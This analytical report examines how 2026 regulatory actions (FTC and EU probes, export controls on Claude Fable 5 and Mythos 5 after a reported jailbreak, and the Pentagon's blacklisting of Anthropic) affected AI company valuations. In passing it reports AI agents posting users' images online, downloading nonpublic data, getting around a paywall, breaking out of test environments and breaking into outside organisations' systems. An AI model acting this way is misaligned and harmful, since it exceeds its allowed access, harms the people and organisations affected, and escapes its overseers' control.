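Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. At the roughly $880 billion valuation that private buyers were paying in April 2026, that stake would be worth up to $240 billion, or 8% of Microsoft's $3 trillion value. If the probe had wiped out a tenth of OpenAI's value, Microsoft's shares should have fallen only 0.8%. OpenAI would have had to lose almost 40% of its value to cause a 3% fall in Microsoft's shares, which is about the smallest one-day move that can be distinguished from normal fluctuations.

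Alphabet is an even worse substitute because its Gemini models compete with both companies. A probe that slowed Anthropic could lower the value of Alphabet's stake in it while helping Alphabet as a competitor. Amazon also sells Anthropic computing power, so its shares would reflect changes in that business as well as in the value of its stake.

Competing news had also come out the week before, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on other websites at least 53 times, Deutscher reported. OpenAI had also disclosed that agents had downloaded nonpublic data from Australia's health statistics agency. Investors who lowered their valuation of OpenAI after these disclosures may well have expected a regulator to act. In the accounting fraud cases that Karpoff and colleagues studied, shareholders also lost more from the first sign of trouble than from the investigation.

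### The subpoenas and the demand for testimony

In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for information similar to subpoenas. Each was 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

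Neither step should have surprised an attentive investor. On 30 September, Capelouto and Gold wrote that the FTC was expected to demand information within weeks, and Deutscher wrote that it would later seek testimony from top executives. If most investors already expected both steps, even perfect price data would show almost no reaction on the days the FTC took them.

The FTC presented the escalation as part of a broad inquiry into consumer harm, and a spokesperson told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably remain the target of disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the agency's focus on the company appeared to confirm this. But OpenAI had received a subpoena of the same length, and the FTC had announced more subpoenas for other organisations. The agency named only Anthropic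 as a recipient of the testimony demands, but this is weaker evidence of special treatment than it seems.

The demand for testimony arrived on 26 October, the same day Anthropic published its IPO prospectus and began pitching the shares to investors. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed training its next base model for more than a month, and that four of its models had broken out of test environments in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A day earlier, the company had admitted that Claude got around a paywall to collect voter statistics for the state of Georgia.

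Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which became known at about the same time, was $16.8 billion. It was up 45% in three months, which was slow growth by the company's standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) estimated from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, that Anthropic's value fell about 4% on this news. He thought the fall was small because investors already knew the company had been through a difficult period.

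That 4% change is the closest thing to a price reaction in the week of the testimony demand, and it is easy to misread. A link to the FTC is plausible, but Mowshowitz linked the change to revenue, which is at least as plausible, and the estimate is too coarse to separate the two. Token data in CoinGecko's records also suggest that pre-IPO prices can move by more than 4% within a day without any news.

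The IPO is slightly better evidence. Investors who bought at the offering price in November knew about the subpoenas and the demand for testimony. The shares still closed 17% above that price on their first day, even though US indexes were at seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). So the FTC's probe did not deter buyers. They might have paid more without it, but there is no way to check.

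### What Anthropic told investors about government action

A company that sells shares to the US public must describe the main risks to its business in the prospectus. The risk factors in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) begin on page 26. They take up about 94 of roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Some of the warnings had been public for weeks because Reuters had seen an earlier, confidential version. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) carried the Reuters account on 2 October.

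The earlier version described three measures that the US government had already taken. In February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two models, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions. The company wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the February measures, and that it could face restrictions like June's again.

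Anthropic also warned that the Pentagon dispute could significantly harm its reputation, however the courts decide. Private customers might delay purchases, go without its products or ask for extra protection in their contracts, Nolan reported. Crosignani and colleagues found that export controls also reduced business that was still legal.

Anthropic told investors that the FTC probe could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. It also expected claims for harm caused by its models' answers or by autonomous agents. Almazora noted that courts have not settled whether an AI system counts as a product or a service, which could determine how much of that liability the company bears.

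Anthropic told investors that its public arguments about the dangers of AI could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). This warning is unusual because it suggests that a government might punish a company for what it says, while most companies warn investors about regulation of what they sell.

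A long list of risks in a company's filing gives investors little reason to think the company expects any of them. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) pointed out that companies routinely warn that policy changes could hurt them, and Mowshowitz called such filings mostly repetitious boilerplate. The law encourages these warnings because shareholders can sue over a risk that the company left out, while warning about something that never happens does the company little harm.

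The passages about February and June deserve more weight because they describe what the government had already done. But the warnings attached to them include neither a probability nor an amount, so an investor adjusting a share price for them would have had to estimate both.

### The sell-off of 5 November 2026

Two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The press cited regulation as one of several reasons for the fall. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) listed worries about how AI companies would finance their plans and whether their spending would pay off. Investors also wondered whether the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction.

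The election does not explain the timing of the sell-off especially well. Americans voted on Tuesday 3 November, and the sell-off came on Thursday. If the result had been the main cause, most of the reaction would probably have come on Wednesday, although close races can take days to count. The Nasdaq was also already falling. The Next Web reported that it closed on 5 November about 12% below its October record, which means it had been roughly 7% below the record the day before.

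Even if fear of regulation did contribute, it was fear of limits on data centres, which raise the cost of computing for everyone, including the chip makers and power companies that supply the industry. An FTC subpoena, by contrast, targets a particular developer. A proper test of the election's effect would compare the share prices of companies that depend on new data centres with those of AI companies that don't. If the election mattered, the first group should have fallen much further, whereas doubts about the returns on AI spending should have hurt both.

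The sell-off also shows a weakness of event studies for rules that affect a whole industry. An AI company whose shares fell 5.5% on 5 November, the same as the Nasdaq, would have an abnormal return of zero, even if the election had caused the entire fall.

Anthropic went public two weeks after the sell-off, at an IPO price somewhat below Nasdaq Private Market's estimate for 3 November. The sell-off may be part of the reason, but banks also tend to price IPOs below what they think the shares will fetch, and Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the IPO price. The wider market had not recovered a month after the sell-off. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026) put the Nasdaq at 24,187 on 4 December, slightly lower than on the day of the sell-off.

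### The first enforcement of the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. The date did not surprise investors, because legislators had set it two years earlier, and there was no same-day market reaction to measure, because it fell on a Sunday.

The Commission's first use of the power was less predictable. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about break-ins by their agents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the request on the morning of 14 October, almost five hours before trading began in New York. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later disclosed attacks on three organisations during testing.

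Constantin (2026) wrote in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office was investigating the two companies, but the Commission said it had only sent requests for information. The distinction matters to investors because a formal investigation brings a company much closer to a fine.

Bloomberg reported on Friday 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January (relayed in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that officials were still assessing the companies' replies. Neither company immediately commented.

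Lawyers doubted in October that the AI Act, which exempts research, covers incidents during testing. If they are right, the Commission's probes could end without any penalty. But people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

For a developer of general-purpose models, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher of the two for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and four such quarters would come to $67.2 billion. On that turnover, the maximum would be:

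**3% × $67.2 billion = about $2.0 billion**

The Act uses turnover from the financial year before the decision. For a decision in 2027, that year would be 2026, when Anthropic's revenue will probably be lower than $67.2 billion because the company was much smaller at the start of the year.

The maximum fine of $2 billion would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's $1.9 trillion market value at the close on 30 November, or about 11 cents a share. The opening price on its first day of trading valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026).

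The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is a greater threat than a fine. If Europe accounts for 20% of Anthropic's value, and investors see a 5% chance that the Commission will permanently shut the company out of the European market, the expected loss is 0.05 × 20%, or 1% of the company's value. That is ten times the maximum fine. Both inputs are invented, but the expected loss from a ban would exceed the fine unless investors thought a lasting ban almost impossible.

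Anthropic's shares rose about 1% on the Friday of Bloomberg's report, while the wider market fell. If Anthropic normally moves in line with the market, its abnormal return was somewhat more than 1%. This gain does not show that investors welcomed the probes, because the shares could still have fallen just after the report appeared. As of 6 December, the exchange had not reopened, so the reaction over the following week could not yet be measured.

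### Have early-stage probes moved prices?

No one has measured a fall in a frontier AI developer's value that can be attributed to an early-stage probe. The significance of this varies by case.

The lack of a clear fall in share prices is most informative for Alphabet and Meta, which received questions from the FTC in September 2025. Their share prices are fairly steady, so a fall of 3% or more would probably have been visible. Investors seem to have regarded the questions as a minor burden.

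The range of possible effects is far wider for Anthropic on 4 December. In the rough calculation for 30 November, the company's own news moved its shares by about 7% on a typical day. This gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so Bloomberg's report could have lowered the share price by up to about 13%. The result rules out only larger falls, such as the 15.8% average that Karpoff and colleagues found when companies suspected of accounting fraud disclosed an informal inquiry.

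The best explanation for the lack of a visible reaction to the later steps is that investors expected them. The press had predicted the FTC's subpoenas and the demand for testimony, and the EU's information requests had pointed to a formal probe since October. The bad news about the agents was even older, since OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the first break-ins that summer.

The small size of the likely penalties is a plausible explanation for investors' reaction to the EU case. It is less convincing for the FTC case, because a consent order could last twenty years and force a company to change its models. Investors may have thought a severe FTC order unlikely or distant.

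Armour and colleagues found that shares fall mainly when a company has wronged its own customers, which suggests that the American probe should be more expensive than the European one. The EU is looking at attacks on outside organisations, whose losses give Anthropic's customers little reason to leave. The FTC is looking at harm to consumers, and people whose private images an agent has posted online do have a reason to leave. The difference should be largest for OpenAI, but it has no listed shares, so this can't be checked against a share price.

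If the Commission opens formal proceedings against Anthropic in December or January, investors will be able to respond by trading the company's own shares. Bloomberg's report has already led them to expect proceedings, so the price may move more if the Commission decides against them than if it opens them.

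## What happened when the US government forced two Anthropic models offline?

The June export restrictions took Anthropic's two most capable models away from every customer in the world. They were far more severe than the probes of autumn 2026, which left every product on sale. The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic changed its safeguards and made several promises.

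### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable was the public version, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

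Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable that week and found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

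On Friday 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. The order itself arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

### An order about foreigners that affected everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed an "is informed" letter. Such a letter lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs, as the legal publication Lawfare explained. The department had sent these letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security.

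Using one against an AI model was new. Lutnick required a licence for any transfer of the models to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever located, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified several ways in which this stretched the law:

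- The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology.
- It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access.
- It relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied the requirement to foreigners from every country.

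Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review. The legal framework was nevertheless at least plausible on its face, according to Lawfare. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the measure and were not legally required to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

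Americans lost access too because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, business customers posed a further difficulty because many build a model into their own software, where a foreign employee can use it indirectly through an internal tool that sends requests automatically. Even a reliable nationality check on Anthropic's website would have missed these users. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

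The worldwide shutdown may have been intentional. FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026) mentions a report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick the order meant the models could not be available at all, and that Lutnick replied, "that's the point." If the report is accurate, the government used the rule about foreigners to take the models offline.

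### Two accounts of the flaw

The government published no technical explanation. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down…* (Nolan, 2026) recounts press reports that officials acted on Jassy's warning, concerns about cyberattacks and a fear that people in China had gained access. The administration also said Anthropic had not taken the jailbreak seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The investor David Sacks, an ally of President Trump, said the company had "refused to fix" it.

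A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw Fable as a security threat. The two accounts could both be true. Anthropic had learned of the flaw from Amazon, but it could have been treating this as a routine report without knowing that the government was about to act.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the jailbreak had revealed a few minor, previously known software weaknesses that other public models could also find. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a weakness. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5.

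Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they are specific enough for others to repeat. If the results are right, the reported flaw gave attackers almost nothing new. The tests do not show whether someone could have found a worse flaw and reached the abilities behind Fable's safeguards. Officials may have had those abilities in mind. Senator Mark Warner said the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified test systems within hours. No one has publicly verified this.

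On 23 June FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated a 52% chance that the order was mainly political leverage. It gave 30% to a genuine worry about foreign access, 10% to an honest mistake and 8% to danger from the model's abilities themselves. It favored the political explanation partly because the government had singled out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. That argument weakened three days later, when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

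### From the talks to the return

Anthropic technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, but the day's talks ended with the controls still in place, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. At the G7 summit that week, the administration refused to exempt allied countries. It wanted a full account of the roughly 50 to 150 organisations that had received Mythos, and safeguards close to "jailbreak-proof", a standard security experts consider impossible to meet.

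FutureSearch reported that by 18 June officials had accepted that no model can be completely jailbreak-proof, and that the two sides had begun designing a scale for jailbreak severity. The same day, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick asking him to justify the order (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026, published by Rep. Liccardo's office). Trump, who had met Amodei at the summit, then said in an interview that Anthropic was not a national security threat: "not now, but a week ago, maybe."

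On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable stayed offline. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Fable had been available to the public for three days before the order and was then unavailable for more than two weeks.

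### What the available prices showed

The order reached Anthropic 81 minutes after the US stock exchanges had closed for the weekend, and Anthropic was not yet listed, so the quickest reaction came from cryptocurrency platforms. A perpetual contract (a futures contract with no end date) tied to Anthropic's value fell 3.7% to about $1,627 on one such platform, Hyperliquid, according to *Anthropic Pre-IPO Bets Slide After US Ban Hits Claude Fable 5*. A token tied to the company's value reportedly fell about 9%.

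At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, these falls imply losses of $36 billion and $87 billion. The gap between these figures is a reason to doubt both. The open contracts on Hyperliquid were worth only about $8.6 million, less than a thousandth of one percent of the company's valuation, so a few traders could have moved the price. An Anthropic token has also swung by 12% in a day. The perpetual contract had already dropped from a high above $1,800 to about $1,690 before the fall that the article linked to the order.

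The prices do fit poorly with a belief that the government had crippled Anthropic. A fall of a third or more would have stood out even in such thin markets. Traders may have thought the models unimportant to Anthropic's value, or they may have expected the order to be brief. FutureSearch's forecast allows a rough illustration. On 18 June it saw an 85% chance that a model of this class would be available in May 2027, and so a 15% chance that none would. Suppose traders agreed, and thought that a brief ban would cost Anthropic 1% of its value and a lasting one 19%:

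**0.15 × 19% + 0.85 × 1% = 2.85% + 0.85% = 3.7%**

The loss from a lasting ban could therefore have been about five times the observed fall. This estimate depends on the 1% figure, which is an assumption.

Listed shares could first react on Monday 15 June. Amazon rose 3.16% to $246.10 that day and the Nasdaq Composite rose 3.1%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). Alphabet, which also owns part of Anthropic, gained between 2% and 3%, based on Barchart's *Stocks Settle Sharply Higher as US-Iran Peace Deal Spurs Optimism*. If both shares normally move in line with the Nasdaq, Amazon's abnormal return was about +0.1% and Alphabet's was between −0.1% and −1.1%, neither of which is distinguishable from zero.

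The whole market was responding to news of a peace agreement between the United States and Iran, which had pushed down the price of oil. Benzinga's *What's Going On With Amazon Stock Monday?* (2026) attributed Amazon's rise to the agreement and did not mention Anthropic. Even on a quiet day, the order's effect on Amazon's share price might have been too small to notice. Amazon was worth roughly $2.6 trillion, so even if it had owned all of Anthropic, a loss of $36 billion would have lowered its shares by only 1.4%.

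A week later, while Fable was still offline, Alphabet's shares fell 6% during trading and Amazon's dropped sharply. Reuters' *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (2026) attributed both declines to worries about spending on AI. It also reported that the Nobel laureate John Jumper was leaving Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, for Anthropic. An event study with a window of six trading days would have counted these losses as effects of the order.

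### One forecaster's estimates

FutureSearch forecast Anthropic's value shortly before the order, during the ban, and after the government lifted it. Its *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) covers the company's market value 90 days after its IPO. The low and high figures in the table mark an 80% range, with a 10% chance of a result below it and a 10% chance of one above it.

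| FutureSearch's estimate | Before the ban | During the ban, 18 June | After the lifting, 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median value | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | about $1.1 trillion |
| Low end of value | $750 billion | $627 billion | about $720 billion |
| High end of value | $1.60 trillion | $1.84 trillion | – |
| Median IPO date | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | November 2026 |
| Late end of IPO date | May 2027 | April 2028 | during 2027 |

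The median rose only slightly. FutureSearch attributed the rise to SpaceX's successful IPO, which had made investors more generous towards very large AI companies. It expected the ban to do little harm to revenue because Claude Code, Anthropic's fast-growing programming product, ran on older models that the ban did not affect.

In FutureSearch's forecasts, the damage was in the bad scenarios. The low end fell by $123 billion during the ban and then regained about $93 billion, or three quarters of the loss. FutureSearch did not expect a full recovery, because investors now knew that the government could switch off Anthropic's best product. It also estimated that the ban reduced the chance of an IPO before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, since Anthropic would have had to explain an unresolved order to regulators and investors.

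These are one forecaster's estimates, and no one bought or sold shares at these values. The high end rose by $240 billion during the ban while the low end fell, so the forecaster had become less certain overall, which may explain some of the fall in the low end. The estimates also look too low so far, because Anthropic was worth about $1.9 trillion on 30 November, above the top of the range from June, although the 90 days do not end until February 2027.

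FutureSearch was fairly accurate about the length of the ban. Its median date for Fable's return to American users was 12 July in its 18 June forecast, 7 July in its 20 June forecast and 9 July in its 23 June forecast. Fable returned on 1 July. But FutureSearch had expected foreigners to remain without access, probably for the rest of 2026, and they regained it on the same day as Americans.

The ban also did not visibly drive customers away in large numbers. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the quarter that began the day Fable returned. Some customers may have bought less because of the ban, but that effect cannot be separated from everything else that affected the quarterly total.

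### What each side gave up

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and when it does, Fable's users get an answer from the older Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

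According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the controls after Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity.

Anthropic published a longer list of its own:

- It will give government partners earlier and wider access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
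- It will notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- It will assign teams and a significant amount of computing power to joint research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

It is hard to judge how much of this was new, because Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and described the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. It had also argued publicly that governments should be able to block unsafe models, so giving government testers earlier access required little compromise of its principles. The company did not say how much the computing power and staff cost.

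The government gave up the licence requirement for both models, including for foreigners. It had also dropped its demand for jailbreak-proof safeguards. But Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The reported terms contain no admission that the department had exceeded its powers, so it could use the same legal theory against another model.

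In practice the government also gained influence over later releases. Trump had signed an executive order in early June setting up a voluntary system for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. After the ban, developers deciding whether to volunteer knew that officials could force a model offline if it alarmed them after launch.

### Why did the government lift the order?

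The official explanation is that the fix worked. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The department had also made Fable's return depend on resolving the jailbreak. The fix explains much of Fable's return but much less of Mythos's. Mythos had fewer safeguards and came back first, with a list of users approved by the government. Officials had also lowered the standard for the fix during the talks. The classifier was probably necessary for Fable's return, but it does not explain why officials became willing to accept an imperfect one.

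Protest from the industry may have helped get the order lifted. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work, Baran (2026) reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Within a week officials had accepted the experts' point that perfect safeguards are impossible. Yet they kept Fable offline for another 12 days, so the protest alone did not persuade them to lift the order. Lutnick credited Anthropic's commitments and not the critics, though an official would rarely credit critics in writing.

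The commercial pressure on Anthropic was clearest. Its most advanced product was offline while it was preparing an IPO, and Bove argued that open hostility with the government could have hindered the listing. There is less evidence of commercial pressure on the government. Amazon's shares had not fallen in response to the order, and the losses in the cryptocurrency markets were too small to worry senior officials. Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that foreign customers would move to Chinese models, and Lutnick later said the review would strengthen America's leadership in AI. Officials may have shared that concern, but no one has shown that it determined their decision.

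The documents are most consistent with a bargain between the government and Anthropic. Lutnick mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government when he partly released Mythos, and he cited the company's commitments as the basis for lifting all the controls four days later. He also threatened to restore the controls if Anthropic broke those commitments, which would make little sense if the new classifier had removed the danger. On this reading, the classifier was one of the terms of the bargain, and the coming IPO gave Anthropic a reason to accept them.

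Alternatively, the government may have already wanted to end the dispute and used Anthropic's commitments to save face. A week before the first concession, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a threat. Fox Business found it unclear which assurances had changed officials' minds. Under this interpretation, the commitments would have mattered less to the outcome, although Anthropic still made them.

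The outcome is therefore a settlement, although Lutnick's statement that the controls "are withdrawn" and Anthropic's description of the order as a misunderstanding both make it sound like a retraction. Anthropic changed its product in response to the flaw behind the order, accepted more blocked requests as a result, and made commitments that the government named as its reason for lifting the controls. The earlier partial release of Mythos, on 26 June, softened the order without ending it, because the licence requirement still applied to Fable and to everyone not on the list.

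The settlement is looser than a consent order. Anthropic published its commitments in a blog post, many of them in general terms, and the government has threatened to reimpose the licence requirement if the company breaks them.

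## What did the Pentagon's blacklisting cost Anthropic, and why has it lasted?

The export restrictions of June 2026 lasted 18 days. Anthropic's older dispute with the US government over how the military may use Claude was still unresolved more than nine months after the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed many uses that its public terms did not, including offensive cyber operations. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

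The fullest public account of what happened next is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out mostly undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude for a new platform and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its own restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance laws were not written for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

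The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful missions the military could carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations beyond its usage terms. Still, any commander would want to avoid having to call a supplier in the middle of an operation.

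On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses, or the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

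### What the government ordered

At 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic. "This decision is final," he wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

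Trump's order covered the government's own use of Claude, including at agencies outside defence. The Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission acted on it within days. Hegseth's ban applied to private companies, even for work unrelated to the military.

Michael wrote a four-page justification afterwards, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. He relied on two laws, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. Section 3252 of the US military code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives a similar power over government technology purchases more broadly.

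Anthropic had to bring two cases, and it filed both on 9 March. It could challenge the section 3252 designation in an ordinary federal trial court, so it sued in San Francisco. It filed the other case in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because only that court can hear challenges under the 2018 law.

Hegseth's post went much further than his powers under section 3252. Anthropic told customers that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and Lin later agreed that the section gave Hegseth no power to ban unrelated business. But in the first weeks, customers had only Anthropic's assurance, which contradicted the defence secretary's post.

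### Two courts, two answers

On 26 March, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Semafor cited a report that the ruling had eased fears that Anthropic would become a pariah and lose customers outside defence.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered whether the designation was lawful. The three judges weighed the harm each side would suffer in the meantime and thought "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than keeping judges out of military purchasing during a war. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called this a "resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News reported, although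 the decision applied only until the final ruling.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand, and that Hegseth had violated section 3252. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his presidential powers, along with its claims against several agencies.

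A week later Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". He was legally correct, because Lin had no authority over the designation under the 2018 law. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) could give the impression that he was defying the judge.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Trump appointed both, and President Biden appointed Lin. But Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, is also a Republican appointee, so politics alone does not explain the split.

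The blacklisting has lasted partly because the two laws are worded differently. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, and Lin found that Anthropic's conduct did not meet this definition. The 2018 law also covers those who "otherwise manipulate" a system. Katsas and Rao took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, with or without bad intent, which made Anthropic's motives irrelevant. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they found restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

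Henderson argued that Congress had meant to stop hostile actors who use deception. She wrote that under the majority's reading, any contractor that can enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a security risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the law's history points to a narrower purpose. CCIA warned that the ruling could let officials coerce technology suppliers, but it is a trade association of such suppliers and filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

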